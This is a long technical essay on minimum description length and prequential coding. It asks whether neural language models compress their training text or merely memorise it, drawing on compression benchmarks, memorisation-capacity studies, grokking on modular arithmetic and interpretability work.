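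A rule based on the shapes of the animals might take 20,000 bits to describe and never make a mistake. Its total would then be shorter, so minimum description length would select it. With only 10,000 photographs, however, the shortcut would have the shorter total, at 2,860 bits against 20,000. The shape rule does better on larger data sets because each mistake the shortcut makes adds bits to its total. If the data include no exceptions, with every cow on grass and every camel on sand, the shortcut makes no mistakes and its total stays shorter however many photographs there are.

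Freeborn requires a regularity to give a short description of the data and also to hold in other data from the same source and when conditions change in relevant ways. A compressed file cannot show by itself that the regularity holds more widely, because it records only how well the model did on the data it contains.

### Large networks and short descriptions

Some researchers object that the size of a network is irrelevant. They point to an ideal predictor that Solomonoff described in 1964, which runs every possible program at once. It discards the programs that don't match the data so far and combines the predictions of the rest. The predictor would be infinitely large, yet it would generalise extremely well. On this view, a large neural network is a rough approximation to such a collection, so any penalty for length should apply to each program, not to the collection as a whole.

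The objection is right about raw size, but Solomonoff's predictor still penalizes longer programs. It weights each program's prediction by 2^−n, where n is the program's length in bits, so every extra bit halves the program's influence. Mahoney's *Data Compression Explained* states the corresponding rule for data, that a string whose shortest description has n bits has a probability of about 2^−n. After a million sums, the 1,000-bit addition program and a table of all the sums seen so far would both still match the data, but the table is 34 million bits long, so its prediction would have almost no influence.

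The predictor can also be specified in a few sentences, although it would need infinite memory and time to run. The size constraint applies to the length of the shortest description, and the number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to that length.

Counting parameters can greatly underestimate or overestimate how many bits a model should be charged for. According to the Hutter Prize page, a single real number with enough digits could hold the entire gigabyte of Wikipedia, yet some standard statistical formulas would charge only a few bits for it because it is one parameter. Conversely, a network may have millions of 32-bit parameters, although most of those bits could change without affecting its predictions.

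*The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (Blier and Ollivier, 2018) measures how misleading a raw count of a network's parameters can be. It calculates how many bits a sender would need to transmit the correct labels for MNIST, a collection of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, to someone who already has the images. Without a model, the labels take 199,000 bits. A two-part code that sends all of a network's parameters at full precision takes more than 8.6 million. Methods for shrinking networks reduce this, but it remains above 400,000 bits. By these measures, the networks do not compress the labels, even though they classify over 98 per cent of new images correctly.

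### Sending a model without its parameters

Blier and Ollivier's solution was prequential coding, which never sends the parameters. "Prequential" is short for "predictive sequential", and Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, trace the method to the statistician Philip Dawid in 1984. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained network, training program and random seed, so they always get the same result from the same data.

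The sender encodes the first few labels by treating all ten digits as equally likely. Both sides then train identical networks on those labels. The sender uses its network to encode the next block, the receiver uses its own to decode it, and both train again on everything sent so far. They continue until the receiver has all the labels. By then the receiver also has the final network, although the sender never transmitted any parameters.

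The model's size is still counted through the early labels, which take many bits because the network has not yet learned to predict them. The only other things counted are the training program and the description of the untrained network, both of which are short. The starting parameters must come from a simple rule or a random seed, because an already trained network could contain the answers, just like the cheating decompressor.

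With this method, Blier and Ollivier transmitted the MNIST labels in 4,100 bits, about a fiftieth of the plain length, using a network that classified 99.5 per cent of new images correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of 50,000 small colour photographs, they reduced the labels from 166,000 bits to 45,300. They concluded that the number of parameters does not prevent compression.

Prequential coding penalises memorisation because the network has to predict each label before it trains on it. In the example of the million sums, a learner that only stored the sums it had seen would need the full 34.2 bits for every new one, since the chance that even one pair of numbers would come up twice is about one in 200 million. Its total would be 34.2 million bits, the same as for the plain list. A learner that learned to add after 1,000 examples would use about 34,200 bits for those and almost none for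 the rest.

Random labels show the same difference. Neural networks can learn to reproduce them perfectly on the training data, but Blier and Ollivier prove that almost no set of random labels can be compressed. The chance of saving more than 11 bits is at most one in 1,024, whatever code the sender uses. Describing a network that has stored the labels takes as many bits as the network saves.

The method can make a large network look worse than it is, because with only a few examples the network may overfit and predict the next block worse than uniform guessing would. One of Blier and Ollivier's networks beat uniform guessing on new CIFAR-10 labels after 1,000 examples, but needed 5,000 to make up for its poor early predictions. Switching between several models during the transmission reduces this problem.

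Prequential coding gives a single length for the data and the model together. To estimate the model's share, researchers subtract the bits the final network would need to encode the same data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) explains that this difference is the area between the training loss curve and its final level. It is 34.2 million bits for the learner that memorises sums, which is the size of the table it has built, and about 34,200 bits for the learner that discovers addition. The second figure is much larger than the length of the addition program because it includes the bits used to encode the examples the learner needed.

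This subtraction does not obviously measure the model's length, since the message encodes only labels, not parameters. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) uses the method but calls it crude and not rigorous. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) supplies part of the missing proof. It shows that, on average, the difference is at least the description length of the trained parameters in a code suited to the networks that the training method tends to produce.

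Their proof requires the final network to fit the training labels closely and its parameters to leave considerable uncertainty about those labels. A network that memorises heavily fails the second requirement, because its parameters nearly determine the labels. The proof therefore does not cover the case that the lookup-table objection describes. Even so, in tests on 540 image classifiers, the difference closely tracked the gap between performance on training data and on new data, with a correlation of 0.92. Yang and colleagues leave language models to future work.

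Prequential coding also measures only how efficiently a network learns to predict. Donoway and colleagues specify that the information they measure with it concerns prediction, not meaning or internal representations. The method is practical because developers of language models already collect most of what it needs. During training, they record the loss on each batch of text before the network learns from it. If no text is repeated, the sum of those losses is the length of the compressed training data, and they need to add only the length of the short program that trains the network.

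## Whether language models still compress when their size is counted

In 2023 Delétang and colleagues used Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, to compress the first billion bytes of a 2006 copy of the English Wikipedia. With an arithmetic coder, Chinchilla reduced the text to 8.3 per cent of its original size, or 83 megabytes. The widely used program gzip reduced it to 32.3 per cent, and the stronger LZMA2 to 23.0 per cent. These figures exclude the size of the compressors. That hardly matters for gzip, which is tiny, but Chinchilla's parameters take up two bytes each, or 140 gigabytes in all. Adding them, as a two-part code requires, brings the total to 14,008.3 per cent of the text's original size.

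Compressing the parameters would not help much. When Delétang and colleagues tried this on a smaller network, LZMA2 only reduced the parameters to 89.1 per cent of their original size.

### The break-even point

The parameters are a fixed cost, so the result depends on how much text there is to compress. Suppose Chinchilla compresses N gigabytes of text as well as it compresses Wikipedia. The archive and the parameters together take up 0.083N + 140 gigabytes, so the model saves space if

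0.083N + 140 < N.

N must therefore be more than 140/0.917, or about 153 gigabytes. The model needs about 580 gigabytes of text to beat gzip and about 950 to beat LZMA2.

Chinchilla's developers trained it on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 5.6 terabytes at roughly four bytes per token. That is more than 36 times the break-even point. If the model compressed all of this text to 8.3 per cent of its size, the archive would take up 465 gigabytes, and the parameters would bring the total to 605 gigabytes, about 11 per cent of the original. The training data also included websites, books and code, which may compress less well than Wikipedia, but even at 15 per cent the break-even point would be only 165 gigabytes. On this estimate, Chinchilla compresses its training text even when its own size is counted, which a table containing a copy of that text could not do.

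Since the training data included Wikipedia, Chinchilla may have memorised parts of the test file. A two-part code accounts for this, because the 140 gigabytes already include whatever the parameters store. But the 8.3 per cent figure may be too optimistic for articles the model has never seen.

A much smaller model can save more space than it takes up when compressing a single gigabyte. Delétang and colleagues trained several small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on the first tenth of the Wikipedia file. One with 3.2 million parameters compressed the whole file to 17.0 per cent of its original size. Its parameters added 6.4 megabytes, bringing the total to 17.7 per cent, well below LZMA2's figure. For each amount of text they tested, beyond a certain model size, extra parameters took up more space than they saved.

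### Images, speech and random data

Delétang and colleagues also tested the models on small greyscale patches of photographs, recordings of audiobooks and random bytes. The table gives the compressed size as a percentage of the original, not counting the models' parameters. PNG is a standard format for images and FLAC for sound.

| Data | gzip | LZMA2 | PNG | FLAC | Small Transformer (3.2 million parameters) | Chinchilla (70 billion parameters) |
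|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 32.3 | 23.0 | 42.9 | 89.5 | 17.0 | 8.3 |
| Images | 70.7 | 57.9 | 58.5 | 61.9 | 215.8 | 48.0 |
| Speech | 36.4 | 29.9 | 32.2 | 30.9 | 228.2 | 21.0 |
| Random bytes | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 107.8 | 224.0 | 100.8 |

Chinchilla, which was trained on text, compressed images more than PNG did and speech more than FLAC did. It did this even though it processed only 2,048 bytes at a time, while the conventional compressors in the table could use the whole file. Delétang and colleagues think it unlikely, though possible, that websites in its training data contained images or sound encoded as text. They attribute the result to in-context learning, in which a model adapts its predictions to patterns earlier in the same input without changing its parameters. The small Transformer, trained only on Wikipedia, more than doubled the size of the images.

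These results are evidence against the idea that Chinchilla merely retrieves stored passages of text, since no such passage would indicate how bright the next pixel should be. They are much weaker evidence that it has a world model. Neighbouring pixels are usually similar, so a predictor can do well without representing what is in the photograph.

### Contests that count the decompressor

The Hutter Prize and the Large Text Compression Benchmark, which Matt Mahoney has run for more than 20 years, use the same gigabyte of Wikipedia. In both, entrants may train a model beforehand, but its size counts as part of the decompressor, so it has to save more space than it takes up.

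Tommy He's *tufazip* (2026) describes an entry that took second place in September 2026. The entry compresses the file to 105,388,353 bytes, or 10.5 per cent of its original size, counting the decoder and the pretrained model. It is the best entry whose predictions come only from a neural network.

Before compressing anything, He trained a network of 34 million parameters and stored it in 4.33 megabytes, about one bit per parameter. The program copies that network's two trained layers into a network with twelve layers and 163 million parameters. The larger network learns from the Wikipedia text as the program compresses it. The decoder starts from the same 4.33 megabytes and repeats the learning as it recovers the text.

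This is prequential coding with a head start, so the sender doesn't have to transmit the 163 million final parameters. At two bytes each, they would take up 326 megabytes, three times the size of the whole entry. Decoding is slow because it requires training the network again. Delétang and colleagues considered this too much computation for their large models.

With everything included, tufazip needs only 22 megabytes more than Chinchilla does without its parameters. So a neural network can compress even one gigabyte of text very well when its own size is counted.

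### Lookup tables that compress

Some lookup tables also pass this test. A table of how often each byte follows each other byte has 65,536 entries and takes up about 260 kilobytes at four bytes per entry. For English, it reduces the average code length from eight bits per byte to roughly four, which saves about half a gigabyte on the Wikipedia file. That saving is about 1,900 times the size of the table, even though the table records only which characters tend to follow which.

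A program can also build its table as it processes the text. In prediction by partial matching, which John Cleary and Ian Witten introduced in 1984, the program counts which characters have followed each recent sequence. If the next character has never followed the current sequence, the program uses the counts for a shorter one. The decoder builds the same table from the text it has already recovered, so the table takes up no space in the archive. The size constraint rules out a complete table for long inputs, but not tables like these.

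Tables for language models usually count n-grams, or sequences of n tokens. A 5-gram table uses the last four tokens to look up the probability of the next one. For instance, if "the kettle is now" appears 50 times in the training data and "boiling" follows it 20 times, the table gives "boiling" a probability of 0.4.

Such tables grow quickly with the length of the sequences. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) estimates that a 5-gram table for 1.4 trillion tokens would take up 28 terabytes. At two bytes each, the tokens take up 2.8 terabytes, so the table would be ten times as large as the text.

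Liu and colleagues avoided building a table for every length by having their system, Infini-gram, store the training text with a list of every position in it, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. Passages that begin with the same words are next to each other in the list, so the program can find and count them quickly. Given a prompt, it finds the longest final stretch of the prompt that appears anywhere in the training text and counts which tokens came next. The text and the list together take up seven bytes per token, 3.5 times as much as the text alone.

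Infini-gram is probably the closest anyone has come to building and testing a giant lookup table for language. Liu and colleagues gave it 360 billion tokens, or about 2.5 terabytes at seven bytes per token, and removed documents that overlapped too much with the test text. On new text, it gave the correct next token a probability above one half in 47 per cent of cases, compared with 29 per cent for a 5-gram table. When Infini-gram could match at least the last 15 tokens of the prompt, that share rose above 75 per cent.

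It was good at finishing words, common phrases and names. For example, it correctly continued "educated at Tr" with "inity College". It was worse at recalling facts, such as which name should come next, probably because the text it matched was too short to include the relevant context.

Infini-gram fails as a compressor. For more than half of the tokens, its training text contained only one continuation, to which it gave a probability of 1. That continuation was wrong about a quarter of the time, so at least one token in eight had a probability of zero and therefore an infinite code length. The table needs another way to predict continuations that are absent from its training text.

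Liu and colleagues averaged the probabilities from a lookup table, Infini-gram, with those from a neural network. This reduced perplexity, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 73 per cent compared with the network alone, a saving of nearly 1.9 bits per token. Even a network with 70 billion parameters improved. The table and the network evidently did well on different tokens, which is hard to explain if the network was just a compact copy of such a table. However, the networks had not trained on exactly the same text as Infini-gram, so some of the difference may come from the data.

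### Testing on new text instead of charging for size

Researchers seldom add a model's size to its score. They usually measure its loss on held-out text instead. However large the model is, storing the training data does not lower this loss unless the same material reappears in the held-out text. The method is easy to use and does not require deciding how many bits to count for each parameter.

Held-out text is a poor substitute for a size penalty when it repeats material from the training data. A web page may be copied on other sites, or a news agency's story may appear in fifty newspapers under different headlines. If one copy is in the training data and another is in the test set, a model can score well by memorising the first. Removing this overlap, known as contamination, requires judging what counts. Liu and colleagues point out that an identical sentence could be a leak from the test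 set or a quotation that would also appear in ordinary use.

In *Uncheatable Eval*, Tan, Li and Shen (2026) regularly collect newly published text to reduce contamination. They tested 80 models on 7,000 samples of fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and computer code from July 2026. The best model in their main results, Google's Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, compressed the text to an average of 6.0 per cent of its original size. It compressed C++ code to 3.2 per cent and English fiction to 9.2 per cent.

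These rates exclude the size of the parameters. The samples total perhaps 100 megabytes, so even a model with half a billion parameters would be ten times as large as the text.

Tan and colleagues' results also help to show whether Chinchilla's 8.3 per cent on Wikipedia depended on memorised articles. Chinchilla was not tested on new text, but both studies tested the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023. Delétang and colleagues found that it compressed the old Wikipedia file to 8.9 per cent. Tan and colleagues measured 8.0 per cent on English encyclopedia articles from 2026. The newer samples were longer, which makes compression easier, so the two figures are not directly comparable. But they show that a model can reach about 8 per cent on articles it has not memorised.

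Tan and colleagues' data also make it possible to estimate when extra parameters pay for themselves. They fitted the curve

compression rate = 3.200 P^−0.290 + 5.328,

where P is the number of parameters in billions and the rate is a percentage. The curve gives about 8.5 per cent for a model with one billion parameters and 6.5 per cent for one with 30 billion. The larger model takes up 58 gigabytes more and saves two percentage points, so it needs about 2.9 terabytes of text to make up the difference. Developers now train on more text than that, and the extra parameters could therefore pay for themselves on the training data. A score on 100 megabytes of new text gives no sign of this, because it rewards the larger model without charging for its size.

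Even newly published text may overlap with a model's training data. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that it can include copies of older material, that training cutoff dates are often uncertain, and that new models may train on the test set once it is public. They removed near-duplicates from the text they collected, but that does not remove overlap with training data that developers keep private.

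Held-out text also doesn't expose a shortcut that works equally well in the training and test data. A model that recognises cows by the grass around them will pass a test with new photographs if those cows are standing on grass too. Tan and colleagues found that models that compressed technical text better also did better on MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam, with a rank correlation of −0.884 (negative because a lower compression rate is better). But MMLU tests a lot of factual knowledge, and a store of facts would help with both the exam and the compression.

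The test on longer documents is harder to explain with a table of short sequences. Qwen3-8B, a model with about 8 billion parameters, compressed the text between 16 and 32 kilobytes into a scientific paper 1.7 percentage points better than the text between one and two kilobytes in. An n-gram table that uses only the last few tokens should not improve as the paper goes on. A model that keeps track of the paper's subject and notation would improve, but so would one that copied phrases from earlier pages.

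### OpenAI's loss figures

In November 2026, Pachocki published the losses of OpenAI's models on the company's held-out code. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that had begun to produce important results in mathematics. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that these losses use natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.693 converts them to 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. If all three models used the same tokens, the recent model would compress the code into a file 23 per cent shorter than GPT-3.5's.

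Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and that its figures may not correct for this. Longer tokens are harder to predict, but there are fewer of them, so the loss per token can rise while the compressed file gets shorter. Tan and colleagues avoid the problem by measuring bits per byte of the original text. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI also acknowledges that the held-out set is small.

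Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, a colleague at the AI evaluation organisation METR, fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests a mundane explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining, the initial training on text, for two years, and when it did, it also applied two years of accumulated research.

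A faster fall in loss means that OpenAI's models are getting better at compressing this code, but they may not compress it better once their own size is counted. If the newer models have more parameters, a two-part code would add the bits needed to describe them to the total. OpenAI plotted loss against date, not model size, so its chart doesn't show how many bits that would add.

Loss also doesn't measure much of what later training adds. Kaplan points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.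 Two models can therefore compress text about equally well and still differ greatly in what they can do.

### What a network discards

A trained model is much smaller than its training text. *i am, myself, a lossy compression* (Conklin, 2026) contrasts tens of terabytes of text with a model measured in gigabytes. Good lossy compression keeps what is useful and discards the rest. The size ratio alone is little evidence of this, since deleting most of a file also makes it small.

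In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) examined how well language models compress by measuring information in their activations. Their results therefore concern what a network keeps from each input, not how many bits its parameters take up. They define complexity as how much information the activations carry about the input, and expressivity as how much they carry about the text that follows. Ideally, the two are equal, and the network keeps only what helps it predict. For example, if "the kettle is on" and "the kettle's on" always led to the same continuations, an ideal network would not keep the difference between them.

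Conklin and colleagues studied OLMo 2, a family of models whose developers publish copies saved during training. In the 7-billion-parameter version, the activations at first carried more and more information about the text that followed. Later, as the loss levelled off, they lost information about the input but kept most of their information about the next token. The 32-billion-parameter version followed the same pattern. The smallest version, with 1 billion parameters, completed the first phase but then drifted slowly away from ideal compression.

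They also compared 47 models from six families. The ratio of expressivity to complexity correlated at 0.52 with average scores on six benchmarks, while expressivity alone had almost no correlation. Better models tended to carry less irrelevant information along with their information about the next token.

These results are evidence against a table with a separate entry for every input, because such a table would keep all the differences between inputs. They don't rule out a table that uses only the last few words, since it would also discard most of its input. Most of the information that Conklin and colleagues found in the activations concerned sequences of one to four tokens. They compare a language model to an n-gram model that covers the whole context window, smoothed enough to learn from a limited amount of text. Sequences longer than four tokens appeared too rarely for them to measure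 separately. If a network kept track of a kettle switched on three paragraphs earlier, that information would be in the part they could not measure.

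## How much a model can memorise and when it learns a rule instead

A network can be a lookup table with gaps only if its parameters can store the entries. The parameters' size on disk is a poor guide to how much they can store, because many of the bits may hold nothing useful.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much small language models can memorise by training them on random strings. Each string had 64 tokens, each drawn independently and uniformly from a vocabulary of 2,048, which gives 11 bits per token and 704 bits per string. Random strings have no patterns to learn, so a model can beat uniform guessing on a string only by storing something about it. For example, if a trained model encodes a training string in 104 bits, it must have stored 600 bits about that string.

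Morris and colleagues added up these savings for training sets of different sizes. The models stored small sets completely. As the sets grew, the total levelled off at a limit that depended on model size. A model with 6.86 million parameters had a limit of 25.1 million bits, enough for about 35,700 complete strings. The limit averaged 3.51 bits per parameter over 16 model sizes, and the paper's overall estimate is about 3.6.

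Training the same models with 32-bit parameters instead of 16-bit ones raised the average capacity only to 3.83 bits per parameter, so the extra precision added very little. The true capacity could be somewhat higher than these figures because training does not always find the best parameters. An earlier study by Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li counted stored facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter.

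At 3.6 bits per parameter, Chinchilla's 70 billion parameters could hold about 31.5 gigabytes, though nobody has measured the capacity of a model that large. If Chinchilla compresses all of its training text as well as it compresses Wikipedia, it saves more than 5,100 gigabytes. Each bit stored about a passage that occurs only once can shorten the compressed text by at most one bit, so details of individual passages could account for less than 1 per cent of the saving. The rest has to come from patterns that recur across the text, which could include spelling, stock phrases and facts about the world. The same calculation can put an upper limit on what smaller networks have stored, including those trained on the board game Othello.

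### When the text no longer fits

Real text has patterns, so a model that predicts a passage well may not have stored it. A model that completes "2^100 =" with the right 31 digits might remember the answer or might have worked it out. To separate the two, Morris and colleagues compared each model with a reference model trained on much more text. If L_ref(x) and L_model(x) are the code lengths of a passage x under the two models, the number of bits the smaller model has memorised is

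max(0, L_ref(x) − L_model(x)).

If the reference model needs 200 bits to encode a passage and the smaller model needs 150, the smaller model has memorised 50 bits about it. Anything that both can predict counts as generalisation.

The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and was cut into sequences of 64 tokens with all duplicates removed. With little training text, the models memorised the sequences. Their loss on held-out text rose as the amount of training text approached their capacity, and fell quickly once the text exceeded it. Morris and colleagues suggest that a model without room for every sequence has to share information between sequences, and that this sharing leads it to generalise.

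They also tested whether the models could reproduce their training text. Given the first 32 tokens of a training sequence, models trained on very little text always produced the other 32. As the training set grew, the success rate fell, then levelled off above zero, at almost exactly the rate for sequences the models had never seen. Some text is predictable, so reproducing it word for word does not prove that a model stored it.

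Removing duplicates makes the measurement cleaner but excludes much of what real models memorise. A licence agreement or a famous speech may appear thousands of times in ordinary training data, and a model can save many bits by storing it once.

### Addition modulo 113

Networks sometimes replace stored answers with a rule even when they have plenty of room to store them. A clear example is addition modulo 113, in which the numbers from 0 to 112 wrap around like the hours on a clock. For instance, 100 + 50 is 150, and subtracting 113 gives the answer, 37. There are 113 × 113 = 12,769 pairs of numbers, and each answer takes log2 113, or about 6.8 bits, so the complete table takes only about 87,000 bits, or 11 kilobytes. A small network could solve the task by storing the table or by learning to add.

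Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small Transformers on part of a table like this and tested them on the rest. They represented each number by an arbitrary symbol, so the models had no hint that 5 comes after 4 and could learn about the numbers only from how they combined.

In their best-known run, Power and colleagues trained a network on half of the table for division modulo 97. After fewer than 1,000 training steps, it answered correctly for nearly all the pairs it had seen. Its accuracy on the other pairs had barely improved by step 100,000, but then it began to climb and was close to perfect by about a million steps. They named this delayed generalisation grokking.

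The networks took much longer to generalise when they had less training data. On one task, combining rearrangements of five objects, they trained on between 25 and 30 per cent of the table. Within that range, each percentage point removed from the training data lengthened the typical time to generalise by 40 to 50 per cent.

The networks never generalised on some tables. For example, they only memorised the table for x^3 + xy^2 + y modulo 97, even when they trained on 95 per cent of its entries. The formula is a very short description of the table, but training did not find it.

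### The rule inside the network

A network's correct answers on new pairs show that it has learned something general, but not what it has learned. To find out, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) examined the internal workings of such a network in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a single-layer Transformer on 30 per cent of the table for addition modulo 113. It soon answered all the training pairs correctly, and it generalised to new pairs after about 10,000 passes through the training set.

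The network adds numbers by treating them as rotations around a circle. On a clock face with 113 positions, 100 is 100/113 of a full turn and 50 is 50/113 of a turn. Together they make one full turn and another 37/113, so the hand points to 37. The sum wraps around automatically because a full turn brings the hand back to where it started.

In more detail, the network first converts each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give the position of the hand. Here w = 2πk/113, and k sets how far the hand moves for each step from one number to the next. The network then combines the two positions with the standard formulas for adding angles, such as

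cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb).

For every possible answer c, it computes cos(w(a + b − c)). This has its highest value, 1, when c is the right answer.

One clock does not clearly separate the right answer from the wrong ones, so the network used five, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and added their scores. An answer off by 8 scores 0.998 on the clock with k = 14, almost as much as the right answer. But if all five clocks count equally, its total is about 1.4, while the right answer scores 5.

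Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence for this account. The network produces a score for each of 113 answers to each of 12,769 pairs, about 1.4 million in all. A formula with one term for each of the five clocks explained 95 per cent of the variation in these scores. Replacing the network's scores with the formula's reduced the loss on new pairs.

They also tested the account by ablation, removing part of what the network computes and observing the effect. Without the five frequencies that drive the clocks, the network did no better than chance, which is less than 1 per cent correct. Removing all the other frequencies, 95 per cent of the total, slightly improved its answers. A network that stored each answer separately would not be expected to depend on those five frequencies.

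Nanda and colleagues repeated these ablations on copies of the network saved during training and found that it moved from table to rule gradually, although its accuracy on new pairs rose suddenly. The network first memorised the training pairs, then built the clocks while its accuracy on new pairs stayed low. That accuracy rose only after the network lost the memorised answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) explains that the memorised part had acted as noise that drowned out the rule.

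### Why the rule replaces the table

Lack of storage capacity cannot explain the change. Nanda and colleagues' network has roughly 227,000 parameters, based on the dimensions they give. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store about 800,000 bits, more than nine times the size of the complete table and about 30 times the size of the part it trained on.

The explanation they favour involves weight decay, a common training method that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A parameter stays large only if the training data keep pushing it back up. In their experiments, networks trained without weight decay or a similar restraint did not grok.

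*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) develops this into a theory in which two circuits compete, one that memorises and one that applies the rule. A circuit is a part of a network that carries out one procedure, and it is efficient if it can give the right answers confidently with small parameters. The memorising circuit needs larger parameters for every example it has to store, whereas the circuit for the rule doesn't need larger parameters as examples are added.

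It follows that there should be a critical amount of data above which learning the rule is more efficient than memorising. The theory also predicts that a network that has learned the rule will go back to memorising if it continues training on fewer examples than this. Experiments confirmed this reversal, called ungrokking. Networks trained on close to the critical amount could also end up with only partial accuracy on new cases. According to the paper, a single critical size is an oversimplification.

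The two-part code involves the same trade-off between a table of sums and an addition program. Weight decay penalises the size of the parameters instead of the number of bits needed to describe them, but as with the two-part code, the penalty for storing the data grows with the amount of data. Weight decay can therefore favour a compact solution even when the network has far more parameters than it needs.

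Weight decay is not the whole explanation, because Power and colleagues used none in their best-known run and the network still generalised eventually. They did find that networks needed less than half as much data with weight decay as with most of the other methods they tried. Other researchers have proposed that some training methods restrain the parameters even without an explicit penalty.

### What later work has revised

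Some networks learn modular addition differently from the way Nanda and colleagues described. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews evidence that changing the training settings can produce a different circuit. Simple networks without a Transformer's attention mechanism can use every available frequency, which would be 56 for addition modulo 113, while a Transformer uses only a few. The paper looks for one abstract procedure that all these circuits carry out in different ways.

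*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) shows that networks multiply modulo a prime number by adding discrete logarithms, the exponents obtained by writing each number as a power of one base. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is 3^2 and 4 is 3^4, so the network can multiply them by adding the exponents to get 3^6, which equals 1. Multiplication had seemed to need a much messier method than addition because researchers found that the networks used almost all frequencies at once, but this was a result of how they analysed the networks. When researchers arrange the numbers by their exponents, a few clean frequencies appear, as they do in addition.

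This result shows that failing to find structure inside a network doesn't show that the network contains a table. The structure was there, but the researchers missed it because they were using the wrong coordinates. Power and colleagues had already pointed out in 2022 that multiplying nonzero numbers modulo a prime p is the same task as adding modulo p − 1, with the symbols renamed.

An image generator can also learn the circular method. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examined one that received pictures of two numbers and had to draw their sum. The model also grokked, and it used the same formulas for adding angles.

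The long period of memorisation may also be avoidable. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) attributes it partly to an ordinary network's freedom to store answers in ways unrelated to the circle. The paper tests designs that remove some of that freedom, on the hypothesis that these networks will learn the rule directly.

These are all small networks trained on one task, and a large language model may not add in the same way. Grokking also tends to be weaker on natural data. *Omnigrok* (2022) produced it with handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but only in an unusual training setup and less dramatically than with arithmetic.

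In language models, memorisation and generalisation seem to develop together. Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models*, studied Pythia, a family of models whose training data and copies saved during training are public. They tracked passages that the finished model could recite. After 10,000 training steps, about 7 per cent of the total, the billion-parameter model already predicted more than 80 per cent of the tokens in those passages correctly, nearly twice the rate for comparable passages that it never learned to recite. The model's score on a test of basic grammar levelled off at about the same time. These models do not closely follow the sequence seen in modular addition, where a network first stores every training example and later finds the rule.

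### Facts that have to be stored

A model that learns the rule for addition does not need a table of sums, but many facts cannot be worked out from a rule. Knowing that LeBron James plays basketball does not help anyone work out which sport Aaron Judge plays. Even a perfect model of how the world works would have to store facts like these.

In the *Fact Finding* series of posts, researchers at Google DeepMind tried to explain how a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters recalls which sports 1,500 athletes play. They narrowed the search to five layers containing about 50,000 neurons. Given the tokens of an athlete's name, these layers reliably produced the correct sport, but the researchers could not break the process down further into steps that made sense.

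The researchers came to think that pure memorisation has no intermediate steps to find. A network that recognises animals can detect edges first and then shapes, because many pictures share these features and they help with new pictures. If nothing about one athlete helps predict another's sport, no shared feature can contribute to the answer. A neuron can then be described only by listing how strongly it responds to each athlete, perhaps 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge. Each neuron is a small lookup table, and the network adds up thousands of them so that the right sport has the highest total.

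Any network with a finite set of inputs can be described by listing each neuron's response to every input. For the network that adds modulo 113, each list would have 12,769 responses, one for each pair of inputs. Those lists have a much shorter description in terms of angles, whereas the lists for a pure memorisation task have no shorter description, according to the argument in the *Fact Finding* posts.

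The argument assumes that the task is pure memorisation, which few real tasks are. The researchers acknowledge that some surnames hint at an athlete's sport, so the network can combine these hints with stored exceptions. Similarly, adding "s" forms most English plurals, but "children" has to be memorised. The work on modular multiplication shows that researchers can also fail to find shared features because they have not looked at the network in the right way.

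### Reciting text

Reciting a passage word for word looks like pure lookup. In *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, Huang, Yang and Potts (2024) tested whether it is. They took partly trained Pythia models and continued training two copies of each. One copy also received a few new passages at regular intervals and the control did not, so any difference between the two must come from those passages.

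A model with 6.9 billion parameters, trained on 128 sequences per step, could reproduce only about 12 tokens in a row from a passage it had seen once. Huang and colleagues also examined passages that the original model seemed to have memorised from rare appearances, and found that many were templates, number sequences or variants of more common texts.

The models memorised much more with repeated exposure, and models further along in their training memorised more than earlier copies. They also usually memorised longer stretches of normal text than of the same tokens in random order. A model's general knowledge of language is far more useful for remembering a sentence than a jumble, whereas Block's tape could hold either just as easily.

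The control copies provided more direct evidence. The control, which had not seen the passages, correctly predicted about a quarter of the tokens that the trained copies recited. For the rest, Huang and colleagues transferred activations from the reciting copy into the control as it processed the same prompt. This often made the control produce the next memorised token, but almost never the next four. In most layers, more than half of the successful transfers still worked when the control used its own version of the layer to process the transferred activations, so the layers evidently worked in much the same way in both copies.

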